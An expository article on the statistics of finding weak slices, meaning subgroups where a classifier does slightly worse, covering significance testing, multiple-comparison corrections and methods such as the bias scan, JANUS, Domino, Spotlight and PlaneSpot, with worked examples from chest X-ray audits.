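Suppose the hospital observes the expected counts, 16 misses among 200 patients without drains and 40 among 800 with them. The 3-point gap is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap more than twice as large as the one measured. They do rule out the 25-point gap in the earlier example.

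Reading a non-significant result as "no difference" is a common mistake. *Statistical significance and its critics* traces the standard warning, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", to the title of a paper by Altman and Bland, and notes that a test may have little capability of detecting a real effect. A perfect score on a small slice can also be weak evidence. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when 90% of a population receives an unfavourable decision, a group in which everyone receives one must have at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. By the same arithmetic, if a model is right 90% of the time overall, 34 correct answers out of 34 on a slice are not enough to show that it does better there.

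To show that a gap is small, the tester has to reverse the burden of proof. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. He recommends equivalence tests, among other methods. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes these as tests of whether any remaining difference is too small to matter in practice. Singh and colleagues suggest a similar reversal for developers who want to show that their own model is fair.

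This takes a lot of data too. Suppose the model really misses 5% of patients with collapsed lungs in both groups, and the hospital wants an 80% chance that the upper end of its 95% interval for the gap will be below 2 percentage points. It needs about 1,860 such patients in each group.

A pass-or-fail verdict hides this uncertainty. *Same Model, Different People* tested whether fairness verdicts changed when computers carried out a model's arithmetic differently. In one set of comparisons, the confidence interval contained the pass mark for 17 verdicts, and 6 of them flipped. None of the 43 verdicts whose interval excluded the pass mark flipped. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a subgroup that the test does not flag as unresolved, and reporting its size, measured gap, confidence interval and minimum detectable effect. The hospital would report a measured gap of 3 points,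 with a confidence interval from −1 to 7, and state that its test could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more.

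## Searching many subgroups at once

A hospital that has labelled its X-rays for drains has a single comparison to make. A slice discovery method may search thousands of subgroups and report those with the highest error rates, some of which will be high purely by chance. The more subgroups a search covers, the higher the worst error rate that chance alone is likely to produce, so a real slice needs a larger gap in error rate or more examples to stand out.

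### The worst of a thousand candidates

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of inputs wrong in every subgroup, and a method checks 1,000 independent candidate slices of 100 examples each. A typical slice contains 10 errors, give or take 3. The worst of the 1,000 will usually contain 20 or more, and someone who looked only at that slice would think the error rate was at least twice as high there.

If the candidates also include one real slice of 100 examples with a true error rate of 15%, that slice will contain 15 errors on average. About 40 of the candidates with nothing wrong will contain more than 15 errors, and about 33 will contain exactly 15. In a list sorted by error rate, the real slice would typically rank roughly between 40th and 75th.

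The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 1,000 candidates, an overall risk of 5% becomes 0.005% for each. A one-sided test of a single candidate would flag it at 16 or more errors in 100 examples, and would catch the real slice 43% of the time. After the correction, a candidate needs at least 24 errors to be flagged, which the real slice reaches about 1% of the time.

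More data can make up for this. In the formula for a single test, the significance threshold rises from 1.96 to about 4.06 standard errors, which multiplies the number of examples needed for 80% power by

(4.06 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 3.1

With a very large comparison group, confirming that a slice has a 15% error rate, against 10% for the comparison group, takes about 400 slice examples in a single test, about 1,200 in a search of 1,000 candidates, and about 2,000 in a search of a million. Confirming a gap of 2 points instead of 5 also takes about five times as many examples, roughly the same increase as searching a million candidates instead of testing one. For a weak slice, the small gap is therefore often a bigger obstacle than the number of candidates.

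Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when candidates overlap. "Older women" and "older women with a drain" share many patients, so the two groups tend to look bad together, and testing both adds less risk of a false alarm than testing two unrelated groups. Several methods account for this overlap by simulating how bad the worst subgroup tends to look by chance.

### Scanning for the most surprising subgroup

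In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2017) search every subgroup that can be built from recorded attributes. A subgroup may include any non-empty set of values for each attribute, so four attributes with five values each give (2⁵ − 1)⁴, or about 920,000, subgroups.

Their method, the bias scan, looks for subgroups in which an outcome happens more or less often than the classifier predicted. The score of a subgroup S is a likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the data fit if the true odds inside S are q times the predicted odds:

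score(S) = max over q of [ log(q) Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened to person i and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the predicted probability, and the sums run over the members of S. The formula also works for errors if yᵢ marks a mistake and pᵢ is the expected error rate.

This score increases with a group's size as well as with its error gap, which is important for finding weak slices. If the expected error rate is 10%, a group of 100 with a 20% error rate scores 4.4, a group of 1,000 with a 15% error rate scores 12.2, and a group of 5,000 with a 12% error rate scores 10.5. Ranking by error rate alone would put the group of 100 first.

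Scoring every subgroup would take too long, so the scan improves a subgroup one attribute at a time. It sorts the attribute's values so that it only has to check a short list of sets to find the best one, then moves to another attribute. It stops when changing any single attribute no longer raises the score, so it can miss the best subgroup overall.

To judge significance, Zhang and Neill generate many artificial datasets in which the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. They run the whole scan on each dataset and record the highest score. A subgroup in the real data is significant at the 5% level if its score is higher than the recorded scores of 95% of the artificial datasets. If the classifier's probabilities are right everywhere, the scan has about a 5% chance of reporting any subgroup, however many it covers.

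Zhang and Neill tested the scan by planting a bias in 100 observations, adding 1.5 to the log-odds, which would turn a 10% risk into 33%. They varied how the affected observations were spread over combinations of attributes, and compared the scan with lasso regression, a standard way to pick out a few combinations that matter. The lasso did better when all 100 observations shared one combination of two or three values. When the bias was spread over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. They describe this as grouping weak signals. The size of the bias was the same throughout, so each signal was weak because it covered few observations.

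They also found smaller gaps in real data. They ran the scan on records from COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant in a US court will reoffend, after adjusting its predictions for prior offences. Among 1,101 men under 25, the predicted rate of reoffending was 50% and the observed rate was 60%. Among 202 women charged with misdemeanours, the predicted rate was 38% and the observed rate was 21%. The gap was smaller for the men, but their group scored higher (24.5 against 16.0) because it was larger.

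A search this flexible can find subgroups that are hard to name. The group of women, for example, contained only those with COMPAS risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Zhang and Neill had already penalized complicated subgroups, and without the penalty the definition involved two more attributes. In several other datasets, they ran the scan on half of the data and checked the result on the other half. The bias kept its direction but shrank, as expected when a search picks the largest bias it can find.

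In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) extended the scan to look for a subgroup of a protected group that the model treats differently from the same subgroup of everyone else. If the protected group is Black defendants, for example, their conditional bias scan might compare Black men with other men. For yes/no outcomes, the score is the same likelihood ratio, but the expected values come from a second model fitted to people outside the protected group, with more weight on those who resemble the group's members.

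To test significance, the researchers shuffle who belongs to the protected group, repeat the scan many times, and compare the original highest score with the highest scores from the shuffled data. If the model of expected values is sound, this limits the chance of any false report, but only for one protected group at a time. On COMPAS, the scan picked out Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44% of Black men as high-risk, compared with 19% of other men. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, it rated 42% of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 20% of others. The gap was therefore 25 points for the subgroup the scan found and 22 points for Black defendants as a whole.

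Boxer and colleagues varied the size of the planted bias. They built 100 partly artificial datasets from the COMPAS records, shifted either the predictions or the true risks in a random subgroup, and measured how closely the subgroup each method found overlapped with the planted one. Their scans were more accurate than two rival methods, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost. But the scan always returns its best subgroup, even if the result is not significant, so overlap does not measure how often a small bias would pass the significance test. In a separate experiment on subgroup size, the rivals came close to the scan's accuracy only when the bias covered nearly the whole protected group. Boxer and colleagues conclude that their scan is better at finding "smaller, more subtle" subgroups, although the bias in that experiment was fixed at 1 unit of log-odds, enough to turn a 10% risk into 23%.

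### Bounds that hold for every group

A scan reports one subgroup, but an auditor may want to know how bad the model could be on any group, including one that somebody asks about later. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a confidence bound for each group, chosen so that all the bounds are likely to hold at once.

The statistic is the group's measured performance minus a target, such as the overall error rate. The auditor resamples the data with replacement many times. For each resample, the auditor recomputes this difference for every group, scales the deviations from the original values so that tiny groups do not dominate, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations sets the margin for all groups. In large samples, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 5%. This remains true if the auditor picks the most alarming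 group after seeing the results, because the 5% covers an error in any group.

The margins can be wide. Cherian and Candès, for instance, used 4,000 examples to check a model that outputs a range of values meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They computed bounds for 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input. For intervals covering a fifth of the input, they could guarantee only that the ranges contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time, so the true rate could be almost 10 points below the target.

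Smaller groups have wider margins. With the recommended settings and a cutoff at 1% of the data, halving the size of a group widens its margin by about 40% if the group is above the cutoff, and quadruples it if the group is below. The guarantee also needs a fair amount of data. In one simulation with 200 examples, the bounds were all correct only 81% of the time, instead of the intended 90%.

They suggest a looser standard for finding failures than for ruling them out. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported groups that are false alarms. They control this rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and relaxes the threshold as more groups pass. With 1,000 candidates and a 10% limit, a group that passes alone must have a p-value of 0.0001 or less, but if 50 groups pass together, the threshold for each is 0.005. The procedure therefore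 helps most when a model fails on many groups, and it is about as strict as Bonferroni when there is only one weak slice.

Cherian and Candès varied the amount of data and the pass mark in their simulations, but did not plant failures of different sizes. In one simulation, they tried to certify the stretches where a model's average squared error was below the pass mark. With 1,600 examples, they certified 71% of the qualifying stretches at a pass mark of 0.5 and 57% at the stricter 0.4.

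### Decoys and a second set of data

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a method for auditing language models. An auditor first lists yes/no properties of the test questions, such as "the question is long", and JANUS then computes the error gap for each property. The paper reports how often JANUS confirms planted gaps of several sizes.

To see what chance can produce, they make decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the questions. They then look for a threshold that many real properties pass and few decoys do. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a given threshold is

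(L / K) × (decoys that pass) / (real properties that pass)

They choose the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. For example, if 6 of 10 properties and 4 of 200 decoys passed a threshold, the estimate would be (10/200) × 4/6, or about 3%, which is within the limit.

The properties that pass are then tested on a holdout, a second set of questions not used in the selection. The gap in the holdout must have the same sign and be at least 10 points. This step matters because selection inflates gaps. In one analysis, the only property that beat the decoys had a gap of 36 points in the first set and 5 points in the holdout.

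JANUS has no formal guarantee. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no property mattered, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, depending on the dataset. Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check did so in 1.4% to 1.6% of runs. Having too few decoys was part of the problem. On the worst dataset, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%.

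To measure power, they simulated audits in which a single property raised the error rate. Half of the questions had this property, and the error rate on the other half was 40%. The simulated audits were the same sizes as three real ones, one on questions they wrote themselves and two on the public benchmarks MuSiQue and LongBench v2.

| Audit size copied from | Questions (first set / holdout) | Properties | 5-point gap confirmed | 10-point gap confirmed | 15-point gap confirmed | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
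|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own questions | 80 / 80 | 10 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 75 / 75 | 7 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 55 / 60 | 41 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

These audits have low detection rates partly because they are small and partly because they use the stricter threshold and split the data. By the single-test formula, an ordinary test of one property on all 160 questions in the first row would detect a 15-point gap a little under half the time, compared with 8.7% for the audit. At the LongBench size, an audit is more likely to report a gap when none exists (8.5%) than to confirm a real 15-point gap (3.8%), although the two simulations differed in some details.

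In the real audits, JANUS confirmed six patterns in the home-made questions and none in either benchmark. The largest was a 57.5-point gap between questions that needed several table lookups and questions that needed one. SliceLine, an algorithm that searches for combinations of properties with high error, returned a group in LongBench v2 where the model got 93% of the questions wrong, compared with about half of all questions. Repantis and colleagues caution that JANUS's empty result in the benchmarks does not rule out moderate gaps.

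The 10-point minimum limits the detection of weak slices more than sample size does. If the true gap is 3 points, more data brings the holdout gap closer to 3, so the method will almost never report it. To find such gaps, an auditor would have to lower the minimum and use a significance test on the holdout instead.

The first stage also has to select the real slice. In the example with 1,000 candidates, suppose the auditor retests every candidate with at least 15 errors on holdout data. The real slice has a 54% chance of being retested, but about 73 false ones are retested too, and the holdout test must correct for the total number of candidates it tests.

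### Selection inside a slice

All these corrections account for choosing among groups. A search can also involve choosing among the members of a group, and correcting for the number of groups does not account for that.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that is right about 90% of images of "zebras with people". A method that looks for errors may return only the 10% that the model got wrong. A user who sees only these images could easily conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

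The returned set would also get a perfect precision-at-10, since all its members belong to the group. It would look the same if the model had a 10% error rate on every other kind of image, in which case there would be no slice. To find out whether there is one, the user has to collect images that fit the description, whether or not the model got them right, and measure the error rate on those.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, did this with 15 computer science students. The researchers trained a model to recognize objects in everyday photographs and produced 60 candidate slices for five kinds of object, such as trains and broccoli. Twenty came from Domino and 20 from PlaneSpot, a method by Plumb and colleagues that clusters images on a two-dimensional map. The baseline was 20 random samples of the model's errors. Each student saw the top 20 images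 from each of 12 slices, with the errors marked, and wrote what kind of image the model seemed to fail on. Three students described each slice.

The researchers then looked for up to 40 new images matching each description and found at least 15 images for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object overall. Of the 136 descriptions, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

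Descriptions that fitted their slice well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of these slices.

Some of the "incorrect" descriptions may have described real but weaker slices, because a group with a 10-point gap counted as incorrect. Accuracy was also measured on only 15 to 40 images per group. When accuracy is near 50%, that gives a standard error of 8 to 13 points, so chance must have decided some of the cases near the 20-point cutoff. The study by Johnson and colleagues therefore provides little evidence about whether people can describe a weak slice correctly.

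### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, avoided several of these problems when they audited a model that detects enlarged hearts. They used a simplified version of Domino to form 15 groups from about 22,000 chest X-rays, then assigned another 22,281 X-rays to the same groups and measured the model's accuracy on those. They counted every X-ray in a group, whether or not the model classified it correctly, and applied a Bonferroni correction.

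Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 discovered groups. Across 17 groups defined by recorded information, such as age, race and other illnesses, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Eleven of the 15 discovered groups differed significantly in accuracy from the rest of the data, as did 8 of the 17 recorded ones. With so few groups and so much data, even small gaps can be detected. By the single-test formula, corrected for 15 groups, a test on a group of 2,000 X-rays would reliably detect a gap of about 3 percentage points.

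The wider range looks like strong evidence for automatic discovery, but much of it probably comes from how the method forms the groups. The simplified Domino does not see the true labels, but it does see the model's predictions, and this model is much less reliable when it predicts an enlarged heart. It detects 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly clears 94% of the other patients, and its overall accuracy is 0.87, which implies that about 15% of the X-rays show an enlarged heart. From these figures,

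accuracy when the model predicts "enlarged" = (0.15 × 0.47) / (0.15 × 0.47 + 0.85 × 0.06) ≈ 0.58

accuracy when it predicts "not enlarged" = (0.85 × 0.94) / (0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.53) ≈ 0.91

Splitting the X-rays by the model's answer, without clustering, therefore gives a range of about 0.58 to 0.91, nearly the same as the range across the 15 groups.

The worst group is close to being one half of that split. The model called 98% of both the sick and the healthy patients in it positive, and Bissoto and colleagues themselves label it "positive preds". The next two worst groups, at 0.76 and 0.77, also contain unusually many positive predictions. Without these three, the discovered groups range from 0.83 to 0.92, which is narrower than the range for recorded information. (This comparison is somewhat harsh, since removing positive predictions raises the accuracy of what is left.)

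The team's earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), supports this. The team varied how much weight the clustering gave to the model's predictions, and the gap between the best and worst groups grew as the weight increased. Up to a point, the added weight did not make the groups less coherent. In a collection of skin images, they found a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers on which the model was only 5% accurate. At most 17 of its roughly 700 mistakes can be missed cancers, so nearly all of the group must be harmless lesions that the model called malignant.

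Finding a group of false alarms is useful, but a hospital can do that by checking how often positive predictions are right. To see whether a discovered group adds information beyond this check, an auditor could compare its members with other X-rays that received the same prediction.

Grouping by predictions can also mislead people about who is at risk. One of the 15 groups contained unusually many men and patients with a high body mass index (BMI), and the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. In a second run with a different embedding, it detected 17% in a group of mostly older patients. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics for manual review. But in their table of recorded groups, the model detected 48% of enlarged hearts in men, 47% in patients with a BMI above 40 and 45% in patients over 60, against 47% overall. The model might still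 do worse on men with a high BMI, a combination the table does not cover. But the low detection rate in the mostly older group is not typical of older patients, just as the errors in the returned zebra images were not typical of images of zebras with people.

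## Why clustering methods miss weak slices

The searches described so far cover groups that can be defined from recorded facts. If nobody has recorded which patients have chest drains, a slice discovery method has to form the groups itself, usually by clustering embeddings. It can then miss a weak slice in three ways. The clusters may cut across the slice, the ranking may leave out the cluster that contains it, or a person may look at that cluster and notice nothing unusual.

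### How Domino forms its clusters

Domino assumes that every example comes from one of 25 hidden clusters. Each cluster has an average embedding with a spread in every dimension, a mix of true labels and a mix of predictions. Eyuboglu and colleagues call this an error-aware mixture model, because an ordinary one would describe only the embeddings. For an example with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ, the likelihood is

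L = Σⱼ P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

where the sum runs over the clusters j, and P(j) is the share of the data in cluster j. Fitting the model means looking for the clusters that make log L, added up over all examples, as large as possible.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. At γ = 0 they don't count at all. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 in their experiments, and they advise users to lower it if the groups look incoherent and raise it if the groups don't have high error. The Domino software's documentation gives a default of 1, so a user who keeps the default runs a rather different search from the published one.

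The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current clusters to compute the probability that each example belongs to each cluster, which is proportional to that cluster's term in the sum above. The maximization step then recalculates each cluster's size, average embedding, spread, label mix and prediction mix, weighting every example by its probability of belonging to that cluster. The software repeats both steps up to 100 times by default.

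The result depends on where the procedure starts, because it improves on that starting point and can settle on a solution that is far from the best. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from clusters of the embeddings alone, they got groups that mixed mistakes with correct answers. They therefore start each cluster in one cell of the confusion matrix, the table of true labels against predictions. For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, the four cells are correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct all-clears. With 25 clusters, each cell gets six or seven, and a little noise keeps the clusters in a cell from being identical.

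About six clusters therefore start out containing almost only missed cases. Their labels and predictions are the same, so only the embedding can separate one cluster from another. At this point Domino is grouping the misses by appearance, and whether patients without drains are missed unusually often has little effect on the grouping.

### What one right or wrong answer reveals

A rough calculation shows how little a small error gap can contribute to the grouping. Suppose an example comes from a slice with error rate q, and the alternative is that it comes from the rest of the data, with error rate p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average amount by which the example's correctness favours the true explanation, measured as a difference in log-likelihood:

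D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

D is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For error rates of 60% and 25%, as in the simulated models for natural images, D is about 0.27 nats. For error rates of 15% and 10%, it is about 0.012 nats, roughly 22 times smaller. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes 3 nats, which requires about 11 examples at 60% and 25%, and about 245 at 15% and 10%. At the hospital's error rates of 8% and 5%, it requires about 370.

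The evidence adds up if a method can pool it across examples. A thousand examples at 0.0122 nats each give 12.2 nats, the score that Zhang and Neill's bias scan assigns to a group of 1,000 with a 15% error rate when the expected rate is 10%. But the scan scores a group already defined by recorded attributes. Domino has to assign examples to groups one at a time, and the classifier's answer on a single example provides almost no evidence about that example's group.

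The embedding contributes far more. Domino usually compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers. Suppose two clusters have the same spread, and their centres differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in each dimension. The embedding then supplies 128 × 0.1² / 2, or 0.64 nats per example, about 50 times as much as the answer does at 15% against 10%. In practice, the embedding determines the grouping. If drains are prominent in it, patients without drains may well end up together, whatever their error rate. If body size or the angle of the X-ray is more prominent, the clusters will probably follow that instead. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they added each example's loss, which is high when the model is badly wrong, to its embedding before clustering. This often failed, and they suspected that the other dimensions had outweighed the loss.

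The calculation above is an illustration, because Domino's likelihood has no term for correctness and treats the label and the prediction as independent within a cluster. The calculation holds if every example has the same label, since the prediction alone then shows whether the model was right. If the labels are mixed, the evidence can disappear entirely. Suppose half the examples given to the simulated models are positive. Half the predictions are then positive both inside and outside the slice, so a cluster made up of exactly the slice fits the labels and predictions no better than a random one. Domino can find such a slice only by splitting it into pieces, such as its misses and its false alarms.

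Raising γ increases the evidence but adds no information, because it only counts each answer γ times, including the ones that are wrong by chance. At γ = 10, the evidence grows to 2.7 nats in the strong case, well above the 0.64 from the embedding, but reaches only 0.12 in the weak case. A much larger γ would raise that figure too, but it would also give more weight to the chance errors.

If two clusters have error rates of 15% and 10%, a mistake is 1.5 times as likely in the first as in the second. At γ = 10, that ratio becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, while the ratio for a correct answer is about 1.8 to 1 towards the second cluster. Mistakes therefore move into the first cluster and correct answers move out, which raises its error rate and strengthens the effect in the next round. This will probably produce a cluster of mistakes whether or not the data contained a weak slice.

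### Dilution

Even a cluster that captures part of a weak slice will usually contain other examples. Let π be its purity, the share of its members that belong to the slice, and suppose the other members have the ordinary error rate p. The cluster's error rate is

πq + (1 − π)p = p + π(q − p)

so it shows only π times the true gap. (If many members of the slice are left outside, the comparison group looks worse too, and the measured gap shrinks further.) Halving the purity therefore roughly quadruples the number of examples needed, just as halving the true gap would.

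When a slice has a 15% error rate, against 10% elsewhere, detecting the gap takes about 400 examples if the candidate cluster contains only the slice and the comparison group is very large. If only half of the cluster comes from the slice, its error rate is 12.5% and detection takes about 1,370 examples. If only a quarter does, detection takes about 5,000. Dilution matters much less when the gap is large. Half of a 35-point gap is 17.5 points, which a few dozen examples would reveal.

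The formula holds only if the extra members are ordinary examples. A method that favors mistakes when it adds members to a cluster will overstate the gap in the data it searched. Fresh data may not correct this. In the example in Domino's documentation, the software assigns test examples to clusters using their true labels and predictions as well as their embeddings, so mistakes again go to the clusters that are already full of them. To measure the real gap, including the full effect of dilution, a tester would have to assign new examples by embedding alone or by an attribute that a person has named.

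### How Domino ranks its clusters

Domino returns only some of its 25 clusters, five by default in the software. Eyuboglu and colleagues rank them by the difference between the mix of predictions and the mix of labels:

score = Σ |share of predictions in class c − share of labels in class c|

where the sum runs over the classes. With two classes, this works out as twice the difference between the share of members that are false alarms and the share that are misses. It matches the ordering by error rate, which is how the documentation describes the ranking, only if each cluster's mistakes all go the same way. A cluster with 15% errors, half of them misses and half false alarms, scores 0. A cluster with 10% errors, all of them misses, scores 0.2.

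Initializing the clusters from the confusion matrix creates a bigger problem. A cluster containing only misses gets the highest possible score, 2. A cluster containing every hospital patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, of whom the model misses 8%, scores 0.16. About a dozen clusters start with only mistakes, and if even five stay that way, they fill the list.

The weak slice could still appear as a cluster of its own mistakes, but its score would not set it apart. The 16 missed patients without drains and the 40 missed patients with drains would each form a cluster with a score of 2. The model misses patients without drains at a higher rate, 16 of 200 compared with 40 of 800, but the ranking ignores how many similar patients the model got right.

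The software can also use predicted probabilities in place of yes/no answers, which can make a weak slice harder or easier to find. A cluster in which the model is always right but gives the correct answer a probability of only 70% scores 0.6, well above the weak slice's 0.16. But if a model's confidence is lower across the whole slice, its probabilities might reveal a weakness that produces only a few outright mistakes.

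### What a person can notice

Suppose Domino does return a fairly pure cluster from a weak slice, including the images the classifier got right. If the slice has a 15% error rate, a person who looks at 20 of its images, with the mistakes marked, will see about three mistakes. At the ordinary rate of 10% they would see about two, and about a third of ordinary groups of 20 contain three or more. However carefully they look, they can't tell from 20 images whether the group has a problem.

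Domino's automatic descriptions don't help with this. Before it looks for a matching phrase, Domino takes the cluster's average embedding and subtracts the average for the most common class in the cluster. If the cluster also contains examples from outside the slice, and those are typical of their class, the part of the difference that reflects the slice shrinks in proportion to the cluster's purity. Accidental features of the sample then have more influence on the phrase. Because this step doesn't use the error rate, a sensible description such as "X-ray without a tube" shows that the group has a theme, but it isn't evidence that the model does worse on it.

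### Spotlight: searching for the highest average loss

Instead of dividing up all the data, a method can look directly for a region where the model does badly. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, place a soft-edged sphere in the space of embeddings and move it to where the average loss is highest. An example at distance r from the centre gets the weight

k = max(1 − τr², 0)

where τ controls how tightly the sphere is focused. The search adjusts the centre and τ to maximize the weighted average loss, subject to a minimum total weight S. It starts with a sphere that covers the whole dataset and gradually lets it shrink. Without the minimum, the sphere could close in on a single terrible mistake.

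d'Eon and colleagues tried minimum sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights were too selective to show a common theme and the largest took in too much, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. They also fitted ordinary Gaussian mixtures with 20 or 50 clusters for comparison. On three of four datasets, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster, and they concluded that plain clustering tends to split high-loss regions or pick out smaller failures. Splitting is a danger for weak slices even when every piece is pure. A slice of 1,200 examples is large enough to confirm a gap of 15% against 10%, but if four clusters share it equally, none of them is.

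A small gap in performance raises a slice's score in Spotlight only slightly, because the score is an average loss. Size beyond the required minimum adds nothing to the score, so a weak slice covering 20% of the data loses its main advantage over one covering 2%. With 5,000 validation images, a 2% spotlight has the weight of about 100 images. An error rate measured on so few images fluctuates by about 3 percentage points, and the search can choose among a great many positions, so by chance some region will probably have a higher measured error rate than a slice whose true rate is 15%. If a slice is smaller than the minimum, the spotlight has to include other data too. A slice covering 0.5% of the data can make up at most about 25% of a 2% spotlight.

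To find further failures, d'Eon and colleagues reduce the losses of the examples already under a spotlight and search again. Once the strong slices have been found, this search could turn up a weak one, but it would also turn up chance clusters of mistakes.

The failures reported for clustering methods look large. In Amazon reviews, for instance, the first region Spotlight found contained reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. Nearly all of the individual reviews with the highest losses had wrong labels. Spotlight avoids singling out such outliers, but a few confident predictions that count as mistakes only because the labels are wrong can still raise a region's average loss more than a small error gap does.

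### GEORGE and PlaneSpot: clustering in a few dimensions

GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters each class separately. It usually first compresses the classifier's embedding to one or two dimensions with UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points together. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

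In its plain form, GEORGE forms clusters without looking at errors, so an error gap affects the clusters only if it shows up in the embedding. It often will, because the classifier computes its answer from the embedding, and groups that get different answers must differ somewhere in it. *No Subclass Left Behind* links larger accuracy gaps to subclasses that are easier to separate. By the same reasoning, a weak slice may differ only slightly from the examples around it. The clusters in the paper's experiments were also impure, and accuracy measured on them overstated the model's accuracy on its worst subclass, as expected from dilution.

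Coarse clusters make the dilution worse. When d'Eon and colleagues ran GEORGE on face photographs, it produced six clusters, and the images in the three worst had little in common beyond their label. If a slice makes up 5% of the images and falls entirely inside one of six equal clusters, it fills only 30% of that cluster, and a 5-point gap shrinks to 1.5 points.

PlaneSpot gives errors more influence on the clusters. Plumb and colleagues take the images of one class, reduce the classifier's embedding to two dimensions, and add the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate with an adjustable weight. Because performance is one of only three coordinates, the others are much less likely to outweigh it. They fit a Gaussian mixture to these points and choose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which favors an extra cluster only if it improves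 the fit enough to justify its extra parameters.

That penalty is hard for a weak slice to overcome. A cluster with a free shape in three dimensions has ten parameters, so with 5,000 images it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 5 × ln 5,000, or 43 nats. If right and wrong answers were the only evidence, a slice would need at least about 3,500 images to justify its own cluster at 0.012 nats per example, or about 160 at 0.27 nats. Confidence carries more information than a right or wrong answer, so the real requirement may be lower, but in most cases a weak slice will still have to stand out by its position on the map alone. Plumb and colleagues found that some known failures did separate on such maps, though many formed small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return.

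PlaneSpot ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors. This favors larger clusters but doesn't account for how many errors to expect. The table compares this rule with others on three invented clusters, assuming the ordinary error rate is 10% and all errors are misses.

| Cluster | Error rate | Domino's score | PlaneSpot's score | Excess errors | Bias scan's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
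| Bad luck: 20 errors in 100 | 20% | 0.40 | 4 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Weak slice: 150 errors in 1,000 | 15% | 0.30 | 22.5 | 50 | 12.2 |
| Nothing wrong: 300 errors in 3,000 | 10% | 0.20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Domino's rule puts the unlucky cluster first, and PlaneSpot's puts the large ordinary one first. Only the scores in the last two columns rank the weak slice first, because both compare the number of errors with the number expected and take cluster size into account. A user could re-rank either method's output this way with almost no extra work, provided the clusters include correct answers as well as mistakes.

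A method can also merge several true slices into one candidate. Plumb and colleagues attribute a significant portion of the failures of the methods they tested, including PlaneSpot and Domino, to this merging. In those tests the model got nearly every image in the slices wrong. Slices where the model does only slightly worse than it does elsewhere would presumably be no easier to keep apart.

### Manifold compactness: trading loss against coherence

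Yu and colleagues put coherence directly into the objective. Their method uses the same links between neighbours as their coherence score, and gives every example a weight w between 0 and 1 so as to maximize

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the ten nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards high loss, the second rewards links within the slice, and λ sets the balance. The total weight may not exceed a fixed share of the data. Since every example has exactly ten links, rewarding the ones that stay inside the slice also penalizes the ones that leave it, so the objective favours groups that are separate from the rest.

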